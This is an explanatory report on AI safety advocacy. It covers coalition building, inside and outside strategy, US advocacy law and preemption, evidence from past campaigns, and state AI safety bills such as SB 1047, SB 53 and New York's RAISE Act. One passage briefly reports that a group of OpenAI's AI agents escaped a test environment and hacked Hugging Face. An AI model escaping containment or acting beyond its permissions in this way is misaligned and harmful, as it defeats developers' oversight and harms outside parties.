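# Coalition building and campaign strategy in AI safety advocacy

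## Who campaigns on AI safety, and by what means

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments and companies to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include pandemics and cyberattacks that people might cause with AI. The central fear, though, is that companies may build systems more capable than people and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. Some advocates think this loss of control could end in human extinction. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions in the American debate, names Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped launch modern AI, as a prominent member of this camp. An AI safety group is an organisation whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI.

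Advocacy includes more than protest and lobbying. In 2025 BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people, mainly to map the British field. It defined advocacy as any activity that aims to influence decisions in political, economic or social institutions, so a think tank's recommendations to a minister and a public talk both count.

Many organisations campaign on AI for other reasons. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over its use in their industry, parents' groups want limits on chatbots for children, and authors object to companies training models on their work without permission. AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led an ethics team at Google, study discrimination by facial recognition and hiring software. Some of them disagree with AI safety groups about priorities because they regard talk of superintelligence (AI that surpasses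 humans in every domain) as a distraction from harms that companies are already causing.

The difference has practical consequences, most clearly in disputes over data centres. Residents object to noise, environmental damage and higher electricity bills, and stopping a local project spares them all three. It is less certain to help people worried about loss of control of AI. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026), argues that a company refused one site will build in another state or, under a national ban, in another country. Engineers can also make models more capable through better algorithms, without new buildings. These are reasons to doubt that local bans are enough on their own, but how much delay or cost they add remains an open question.

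AI safety groups are a small minority among the organisations that address governments about AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports a word search of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About a third contained "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". The gap is wide, although a word search misses submissions that describe the danger in other terms.

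Individual campaigners can easily join groups whose main concerns differ from their own. Pull the Plug, a British grassroots group, lists industries, communities and the environment as its concerns on its *About Us* page, and it asks for binding citizens' assemblies on AI. But Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report from October 2026, describes a bartender who joined out of alarm at catastrophic risks. Organisations also work with groups whose concerns differ from theirs. Unions, Christian groups and parents' groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside AI safety groups.

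### From expert persuasion to public campaigning

An inside strategy means persuading officials and companies directly, through meetings, expert advice or jobs in ministries and AI companies. An outside strategy means pressuring them through the public, with protests, petitions, press coverage or votes.

Until about 2024 AI safety groups relied mostly on inside strategy. There were exceptions, such as the 2023 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark heads. The letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and thousands of people signed it, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). But the policy gains of those years came from work among experts and officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) lists the main ones. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October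 2023 that included transparency requirements. Britain, which held the first international summit on AI safety that autumn, set up a government institute that hired researchers from leading companies to test models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included transparency rules and required red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Much of this proved easy to undo. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. By that November the EU was preparing to weaken the AI Act and delay parts of it. The British institute survived, but its early access to companies' models depends on their cooperation, and some people who spoke to BlueDot Impact worried that a British AI bill would put that access at risk. Depending on companies'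 goodwill in this way gives advocates a reason to avoid asking for laws the companies dislike.

Industry was meanwhile outdoing the advocates at inside strategy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of American election funders that opposes strong AI regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). It copied the cryptocurrency industry's method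 of raising a very large fund, spending it against candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and helping friendly candidates in both parties.

AI safety groups could not match such sums at the time, and pressure from voters was the obvious way to offset them. 80,000 Hours has long advised people on careers in fields such as AI safety, but its *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) urges ordinary readers to press their representatives. The article argues that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few consider it a priority, so politicians lose little by ignoring it. It also cites surveys in which over 90 per cent of congressional staff say a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. Staff may overstate how open their employers are to persuasion, and the surveys did not track what members then did.

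Events in 2026 drew more public attention to AI safety than any campaign had. Over the summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a global slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026) reported that the question had moved to the centre of the national agenda within a week. Trump rejected a slowdown and said the companies could police themselves.

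The surge also helped advocates who work directly with lawmakers. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz relays the experience of Nate Soares, who co-wrote a bestselling book on extinction risk and used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. Soares arranged to meet one member of Congress that autumn, and about six came to ask how much time was left and what they should do. A hack and a resignation caused the rush, so it is evidence for the value of public attention but little evidence on whether protests can produce it. AI was still not a top priority for voters, ranking 22nd of 39 issues in importance in polling by the analyst David Shor, about level with crime.

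Some people in the field think appealing to the public is a mistake. According to Transformer, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in September 2025 that crude slogans would take over a popular movement and push it towards unworkable proposals. Others fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. PauseAI, an international grassroots group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, replies in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that the field also needs more expert policy work, and that a movement would make governments more likely to act on that work.

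### The kinds of organisation in 2026

Research institutes study the risks and write policy proposals. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, a large one, had about 32 full-time research posts in a 2025 count. Some institutes also campaign now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, began by studying the mathematics of making AI safe. In 2026 it was collecting pledges for a march on Washington, to go ahead if 100,000 people sign up. That October, the Center for AI Safety supported a campaign in which online video creators asked their audiences to sign a call for an international slowdown. The campaign, which also ran a songwriting contest, put the creators' combined subscribers at more than 300 million.

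Lobbying groups take specific requests to legislators and officials. ControlAI, which began in London, briefs members of parliament on the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Policy did similar work in Washington with a staff of ten until most of the field's large donors declined to fund it. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht counts only a handful of safety advocacy organisations in Washington and complains that most of them think alike about tactics.

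Grassroots groups recruit volunteers and organise them locally. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, and new volunteers rose from about 100 a week after the Hugging Face hack to 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI US is a separate body, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes a bitter split between the two in 2026. The organising director of PauseAI US lobbied Congress in person and also ran workshops where members of the public wrote to their representatives. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, trains volunteers to recruit their own teams, especially in early presidential primary states, so that 2028 candidates will have to answer questions about AI. Crowds were still small that spring. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) estimates that a March march on Anthropic's San Francisco office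 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men.

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup from 25 November, gives the fullest current picture of grassroots AI safety groups. The groups wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody checked their claims independently, so the roundup is more reliable on which groups exist and what they intend than on what they have achieved. Gates thinks grassroots work has received far too little money compared with the rest of the field, and that funding would help most if it arrived within weeks. Gates has worked full-time in such a group, and so is well informed but also has a stake in the matter.

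Some groups fund campaigns for or against candidates. Public First Action, which has ties to Anthropic, and Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who favour rules on AI and data centres, support regulation. Their main opponent is Leading the Future. Other advocates go to court. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI.

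The same newsletter describes a problem for every kind of organisation here. It says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its sole funder, and that groups hold back criticism of the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. "Sole funder" is too strong, because Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, was offering up to $20 million to individual new safety organisations in September 2026. But the worry about self-censorship does not depend on Anthropic's leaders being the only funders, and it became more pressing when the company sold shares to the public in November, since its founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes.

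### American law on advocacy, and preemption

An American group's legal form decides how it may use its money. The numbers in the table refer to sections of the tax code.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Only a limited part of its work | May not support or oppose candidates | Can deduct gifts from taxable income; may usually stay anonymous |
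| Lobbying nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | No limit | May spend, provided elections are not its main activity | Get no deduction; may usually stay anonymous |
| Super PAC | Exists to spend on elections | May spend without limit, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them | Must appear by name in public filings |

Many groups therefore consist of two or more linked organisations. Humans in Control has a charity that pays for public education and volunteer training, and a lobbying nonprofit that pays for work aimed at candidates, which the charity may not fund. Leading the Future has a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them. Money given for one purpose cannot always be used for another, and Gates reports that grassroots groups are short of both charitable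 and lobbying funds.

The most important legal term in the American debate is preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, while states such as California and New York have passed their own, and companies would prefer a single national rule. A moratorium, which bars states from enforcing AI laws for a set period, is one form of preemption, and the fight over it produced the broadest alliance in the field so far. Preemption can also be offered as part of a deal. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a discussion draft (a text that legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill) called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, the draft would turn the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law and give more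 money to the government's AI testing centre, and in exchange industry would get preemption of many state laws.

### Researchers and advocates

Despite the new campaigning, the field employs more people to study policy than to argue for it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every advocate in US AI governance. The figure comes from a 2025 count that sorted staff by job title, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, communications and government relations staff counted as advocates, and managers were split between the two. The count found 202.5 full-time posts in research and 55.75 in advocacy. It excluded technical researchers, government employees and most professors.

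The ratio of researchers to advocates is a rough estimate by someone with a stake in the answer, who ran the Center for AI Policy and was arguing for more spending on advocacy. The list of names was not published, but the estimator offered to consider sharing it case by case with people who doubted the method, and others could repeat the count from the same public pages. The count also omitted the Center's own ten staff. Including them all as advocates would have brought the ratio closer to 3.1. Many researchers brief officials as part of their job, but even a generous allowance for that leaves almost three researchers per advocate. A larger problem is that the count predates Humans in Control and the Center for AI Safety's public campaigns, and the balance has probably shifted since.

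The argument for having more advocates per researcher is that research helps advocates ask for better things, so its value grows with the number of advocates. A fourth researcher adds little to the work of one advocate. The argument depends on advocates already knowing what to ask for. Several people BlueDot Impact interviewed were less sure that they do, and advised against rallying the public behind narrow policies before anyone had worked out their consequences.

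## What studies of past campaigns say about choosing an aim

An aim is the specific action a campaign asks a government or company to take or not to take. AI campaigns are too few and too recent to show which aims tend to succeed, but campaigners on schools, energy, food and weapons have been choosing aims for decades. Some researchers have counted how often such campaigns won. Others have asked scholars of protest for their judgement, or looked for earlier technologies that resemble AI.

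### Large and small goals in education campaigns

50CAN is a network of groups that campaign to change education policy in American states and cities. *Goals, Strategies, Tactics, People and Money* (Magee, 2020) reviews its record from 2011 to 2019, when local teams ran 274 campaigns in 17 states. They won 134 (49 per cent), and a win took 1.6 years on average.

Before starting, each team wrote down the policy it wanted and the result that would count as a victory. At the end of the year, staff from 50CAN's national office scored the campaign as a win, a loss or progress made. In 2011, for example, the Minnesota team wanted more families to have access to good preschools. The staff scored that campaign as a win because the governor introduced a four-star rating system for preschools and the state found $49 million for scholarships.

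Teams achieved large goals much less often than small or medium ones. They achieved 56 per cent of small goals, such as free Advanced Placement exams (university-level exams taken at school) for children from poor families, and 49 per cent of medium goals, such as more money for school buildings. They achieved only 22 per cent of large goals, such as an overhaul of a state's school funding system.

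The subject of a campaign mattered less. Win rates were 40 per cent for giving families more choice of school, 50 per cent for new uses of technology, 53 per cent for fairness in funding and hiring, and 56 per cent for raising academic standards. They varied much more between places. The teams in Florida and Virginia won nothing, while those in New Jersey, South Carolina and Tennessee won at least 70 per cent of the time.

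A team is about two and a half times as likely to win a small goal as a large one, so the large goal is the better bet if it is worth more than two and a half times as much and takes the same resources to pursue. For example, overhauling a state's school funding is probably worth far more than two and a half times as much as winning free exams. But a group with large goals must be able to survive losing almost four times out of five.

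Magee also found that campaigns that included coalition building won 7 percentage points more often than average, while those with grassroots organising won 13 points more often and those with policy analysis 13 points less often. These gaps are weak evidence of how well the tactics work. Coalition building appeared in 39 per cent of campaigns, or about 107, so its advantage amounts to seven or eight extra wins. Teams also chose tactics to suit their goals, and may have turned to policy analysis when the goal was hard. Magee gives no win rates by the size of the coalition or by the number of other groups active in a state, so advocates cannot use the review to decide how broad an alliance to build or whether to avoid crowded issues. The political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk has studied those questions directly.

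50CAN was studying itself, which is an obvious weakness. Its staff chose the goals, ran the campaigns and judged the results, and Magee is its founder and chief executive. Writing down the target in advance stops a team from redefining success afterwards, but the team can still pick an easy target, and national staff may be generous to colleagues whose campaigns they helped to run. Generous scoring would raise the overall figure of 49 per cent more than it would change the order of small, medium and large goals, so the order is more reliable. The scores also show only that a policy passed, and it might have passed without 50CAN.

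### The advantage of existing policy

Political scientists with no stake in the outcomes have studied lobbying on a larger scale. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) examined what typical lobbying achieves, because most accounts rely on famous cases. They selected organisations at random from the disclosure reports that lobbyists must file with the US government, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently.

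This gave the researchers 98 issues, from normal trade relations with China to social workers' fees for treating nursing home patients. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted 2,221 advocates into 214 "sides", each made up of people who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. About 40 per cent of the advocates were government officials.

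Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, an article on the book, reports that opposing lobbyists held each other in check on 60 per cent of the issues, and that those seeking change got it within four years on the other 40 per cent. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, highlights the finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. The 40 per cent and 50CAN's 49 per cent measure different things, because 50CAN chose its own goals, while the political scientists studied whichever issues came up in their sample.

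Defending an existing policy was one of the best predictors of an advocate's success. Part of the reason is that most issues raised in Washington go no further because nobody else takes them up, which leaves existing policy in place. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defenders often need not mobilise at all when challenged. Existing policy is also the outcome of earlier bargaining, so the groups that gained from that bargain have a reason to resist reopening it.

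Resources explain under 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's summary at Chicago Reference. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, who revisited the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, say the main reason is that most sides contained both rich and poor groups, so the richest groups often faced well-funded opponents. The result may not apply to AI, where most of the money could end up on one side. Magee's figures also suggest that a group's own budget matters. State campaigns that spent more than $750,000 a year won 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those that spent under $350,000, although the larger campaigns paid about $390,000 for each win and the smaller ones about $219,000.

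Baumgartner and colleagues sampled the staff who deal with Congress, and acknowledge that they probably undercounted disputes in the courts and regulatory agencies. Their results are therefore better evidence about bills than about lawsuits or campaigns against companies.

Campaigns against fossil fuel projects show that stopping something new is often hard, even though it can look like a defence of the status quo. The Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which pays for climate activism, summarises research by Temper and colleagues on several hundred such campaigns around the world. Opponents got 28 per cent of the coal projects they fought cancelled or delayed, and 26 per cent of the fracking projects cancelled. For 39 per cent of pipelines, they stopped or suspended the project or drove away key investors. They got what they demanded in 18 per cent of disputes over oil and gas extraction.

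Most campaigns in every category failed, even with delays and lost investors counted as successes. The fund still calls this record highly effective, and some of the victories may have been very valuable. A planned pipeline already has an owner and money behind it, and goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. AI development also goes ahead by default, since companies don't need a new law to train a more powerful model. A group that wants them to stop is therefore challenging the status quo, even if it thinks of itself as protecting the world from a change.

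### What scholars of protest advise

Lobbying records leave out much of what protest movements do. For *An Expert Survey on Social Movements and Protest*, Social Change Lab, a think tank that studies protest, gathered the views of 120 academics in 2023 on what makes movements succeed in democracies. The lab first contacted about 100 scholars who edited leading journals or whose papers its staff admired. It also asked people on this list to pass the survey to two or three colleagues. Just over half of the original list replied, so referrals must account for more than half of the answers.

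The respondents gave a lot of weight to clear goals. When the lab asked what causes movements to fail, 67 per cent pointed to a lack of clear political objectives and over 70 per cent to infighting, according to Common Dreams' *Disruptive Protest Tactics Are Crucial Part of Driving Social Change, Experts Say* (2023). Only 36 per cent thought that overly radical objectives did harm, and 44 per cent blamed unwillingness to compromise. A radical demand can still be clear. If campaigners call for governments to ban superintelligence by treaty, for example, anyone can tell what they want and whether governments have done it.

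The scholars also rated achievable demands highly, placing them second among the survey's tactical factors, after the strategic use of non-violent disruption. Some respondents disagreed strongly in their comments, published in Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023). One thought that a habit of picking small, "winnable" issues instead of offering a bold vision had contributed to the American left's constant defeats. Matthew Williams of Loyola University Chicago thought movements should do both, by imagining deep change and then working towards it through a series of significant reforms. Another respondent wrote that broad goals can help a movement form coalitions without necessarily helping it to change policy.

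All of this is opinion, and some of the scholars doubted that anyone could answer the questions in general terms. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia gave every factor the same rating to make the point that movements depend on their circumstances. People who spend their careers studying movements may also overrate what movements can do.

Some harder evidence suggests that clear demands help. Mueller (2022), in *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes*, used data on 97 protests in different countries and found that crowds who agreed on their demands were more likely to win concessions. Mueller argues that this is because officials find a single consistent demand easier to understand, and therefore more persuasive. Mueller suggests that movements with several causes take them in turn, with one theme per protest. An alliance of unions, parents and AI safety groups could do the same.

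Another argument for winnable goals is that they help keep volunteers. People who see no progress tend to leave, and they take their experience and contacts with them. A victory attracts newcomers, who make a larger victory possible. By winning, a young group also learns which messages work and how to deal with officials and journalists. And when a campaign ends on a known date, such as election day, everyone can rest before the next campaign.

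The argument is plausible, but it is easy to misjudge what is winnable. In 2024 the group Pro-Animal Future put measures on the Denver ballot to ban slaughterhouses in the city and the sale of fur. Both had a fixed date and a clear result, and voters rejected both. An aim can also be too small. Small victories help a group raise money even when they do little for the cause, which gives its leaders a reason to choose them. Committed activists may leave if the demands seem trivial.

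Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, is the best-known counterexample. It demanded that Britain reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, which was close to impossible. Britain never agreed to that date, but in 2019 it adopted a target of 2050.

### Genetically modified crops and other restricted technologies

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, credits Extinction Rebellion with bringing Britain's 2050 net-zero target forward by one to three years. Charlie Harrison wrote the paper during a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance, a research programme on threats to humanity's survival. Harrison was responding to a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who claims that societies have almost never managed to hold back a powerful technology and cites examples such as electricity and the printing press. Harrison thinks these are the wrong comparison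 for AI because individual inventors developed them without large companies or an arms race driving the work. Harrison instead favours comparing AI with technologies that had strong commercial or military backing and that people opposed because they feared a catastrophe.

For each case, Harrison estimated how far protest (including open letters and other public advocacy) had raised the probability of the outcome. He put the increase at 40 to 70 percentage points for Britain's tougher emissions targets. The table gives most of the other estimates.

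| Outcome | Points added by protest | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard researchers shelve SCoPEx, an experiment on cooling the planet with reflective particles | 30–60 | Universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies |
| European countries stop approving new genetically modified crops, 1999 | 30–50 | Scares over food and cloning; Green parties in government |
| President Reagan turns towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 | The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
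| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident; the threat of losing state elections to the Greens |
| First bans on CFCs (chemicals used in aerosols and refrigerators), late 1970s | 5–25 | Research suggesting that they destroy the ozone layer |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 | American money and technical help |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, 1968 | 1–15 | High cost; doubts about its military value |

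These numbers are educated guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases and invited specialists to correct the history. Harrison also looked only for cases that ended in some kind of restraint. The cases show that protesters have sometimes helped to restrain a technology, but not how often protesters try and fail.

*Go Mobilize*, the study of genetically modified (GM) crops, is more thorough. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians, then spent another ten hours on lessons for AI. Harrison asked whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years.

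European activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s without much effect. The public hardly knew what the technology was, and Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990. The mad cow disease crisis broke out and the first GM crops arrived in March 1996, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997. Newspapers became much more hostile to GM food, though neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had any logical connection to it. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Activists already had organisations in place and could use the alarm.

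Campaigners against GM crops and foods in Europe won a series of limited decisions. In 1997 several governments banned GM products that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets through leaflets and the press. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which halted approvals across the EU. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

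Besides the scares, Harrison gives most weight to two conditions. Activists against GM crops had allies in power, including Green parties in the French and German governments. National governments could also set their own rules, so activists who failed in one capital could try another, and a few strict countries could block a decision for the whole EU. The coalition included environmentalists, consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations. It did not need large crowds, and Harrison found no protest against the crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

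Some of these conditions are missing for AI. A supermarket that loses customers loses income at once, whereas AI companies were accepting heavy losses in the hope of future profits and gave many of their products away. American states can make their own rules, but a company that dislikes California's can move to Texas. Harrison was pessimistic in 2023 mainly because no party in power supported a pause. This was still true in the United States in autumn 2026, when Trump rejected a slowdown.

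Harrison wrote that AI had not yet had an event that alarmed the public as mad cow disease did, and suggested that a strike by safety researchers might have that effect. Three years later, the hack of Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation were roughly this kind of event.

In a comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a reader named Mikhail raised a serious objection to Harrison's comparison. He or she argued that none of the earlier campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments saw as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Mikhail thought AI was more like the railways, and feared that activists would copy tactics that had worked only because less was at stake. Mikhail thought the way to change this situation was a clear scientific consensus on the danger, with activists directing politicians to the experts.

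Harrison replied that what an industry could spend differs from what it does spend. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison doubted that AI companies were spending more. The other campaigns had also involved large sums. Germany's decision in 2010 to let nuclear plants run for longer was worth about €73 billion to energy companies, and the government reversed it a year later. On national security, Harrison pointed out that Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control and that some Swedish politicians thought nuclear weapons essential, but agreed that AI mattered more strategically than any of the technologies in the comparison.

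The objection has since become stronger. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in half a year, nearly as much as the biotechnology industry spent on American lobbying in about six years. Harrison's estimates also give some support to the point about national security. He attributes at most 15 points to protest in the Swedish and Kazakh decisions to give up nuclear weapons, though more in Reagan's turn to arms control. The GM case is good evidence that a small movement can defeat a rich industry when politicians have little reason to fear falling behind a rival power, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that American and Chinese leaders both regard as strategic.

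A campaign can also succeed when its aim is mistaken. Readers pointed out that most plant scientists consider GM crops safe, and Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated them too heavily.

### Tests for an aim

Three questions help a campaign estimate an aim's chances of success before committing to it. The campaign needs to judge separately how much a victory would be worth, as the comparison of large and small education goals shows.

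1. Who can grant it? A campaign should be able to name the person or body, and the vote or signature it needs. The GM activists did well with targets that could act alone, such as a supermarket chain or a national government. A worldwide halt to AI development needs several rival governments to agree, so a group that wants one also needs a first request that a single legislature or minister could grant. It helps if that target has something to lose by refusing, such as customers or votes.

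2. Would a win be visible? 50CAN's teams wrote down the winning result before they started, and any campaign can do the same. An outsider should be able to check the result without asking the campaigners. A law that requires companies to let inspectors test their models meets this standard. A company's promise to take safety seriously does not, and supporters could argue for years over whether it was a victory.

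3. What happens if nobody acts? If the group gets what it wants, it is defending the status quo and a stalemate is enough. Advocates who want to keep a state's AI law start from this position when Congress considers overriding it. Advocates who want a new law need a majority, the attention of busy politicians and probably more than two years, so they should check that their money and volunteers will last that long.

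## The aims open to AI safety groups

As of late 2026, the demands of AI safety groups range from a safety plan on a company's website to a worldwide halt in AI development. So far only a modest one has become binding law in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law passed on the second attempt, after its supporters had made substantial concessions.

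### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write and promote a bill, included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice, now called Encode. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and to be able to shut a model down completely.

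Wiener made concessions in August 2024, before the final vote. He dropped a planned state agency for advanced AI and the threat of perjury charges against developers who lied about their safety measures. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic had asked for changes like these, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost would miss small models used in dangerous ways and give the public false confidence.

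Newsom also asked a group of experts, co-led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, to propose an alternative. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by companies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, which at that point covered little beyond whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he added the experts' disclosure rules and a requirement for outside audits from 2030, but he removed the audit requirement in September. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

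| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to prevent disasters | Reasonable care | None | None |
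| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

Several opponents of the first bill accepted the second, SB 53. Anthropic, which had given the first bill lukewarm approval, publicly endorsed SB 53. Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI, which had not endorsed it, welcomed it after Newsom signed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still objected to any state regulation of AI development.

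The supporters of SB 1047 lost the parts of the bill that dealt most directly with loss of control. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell from at least $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. In return, they got a law that lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its published safety plan.

SB 53 passed where the broader SB 1047 had failed, which fits 50CAN's experience with small and large goals. But SB 53 may have succeeded partly because of the earlier bill's defeat. Newsom set up the expert group as part of his veto of SB 1047, and companies that had just fought off a duty to prevent disasters had less reason to resist a duty to publish documents. If advocates had started with SB 53 in 2024, they might have had to settle for a weaker law.

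New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and cut the fines. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026. This version uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which is the main fear of AI safety groups.

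Other states have revived some of what California dropped. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that resembles California's but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's. New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Congress could still override all of these laws.

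### Testing before release

State transparency laws leave the decision to release a model with the company. In May 2026, American conservatives wrote to President Trump asking him to take away some of that discretion with an executive order requiring safety tests before an advanced model goes on sale, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports. Humans First, led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter. The signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and staff from two AI safety groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. They compared powerful models to nuclear material and to aircraft, which need a certificate before they can fly.

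Trump could have granted this request on his own, and it came from his own supporters, but the measure he signed in June was weaker. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release. Security reviews began in August, though NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported in September that the terms were still unclear.

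On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have outsiders assess their safety practices, and to have the results sent to a committee of independent directors. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) says that this goes little further than the companies' existing promises. It also notes that, according to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The conservative campaigners have therefore won much of the procedure they wanted, but the companies are not compelled to follow it.

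Compulsory testing has more support abroad. Twenty-two political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called on 21 September for mandatory tests and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China matter most here because the leading developers are based there.

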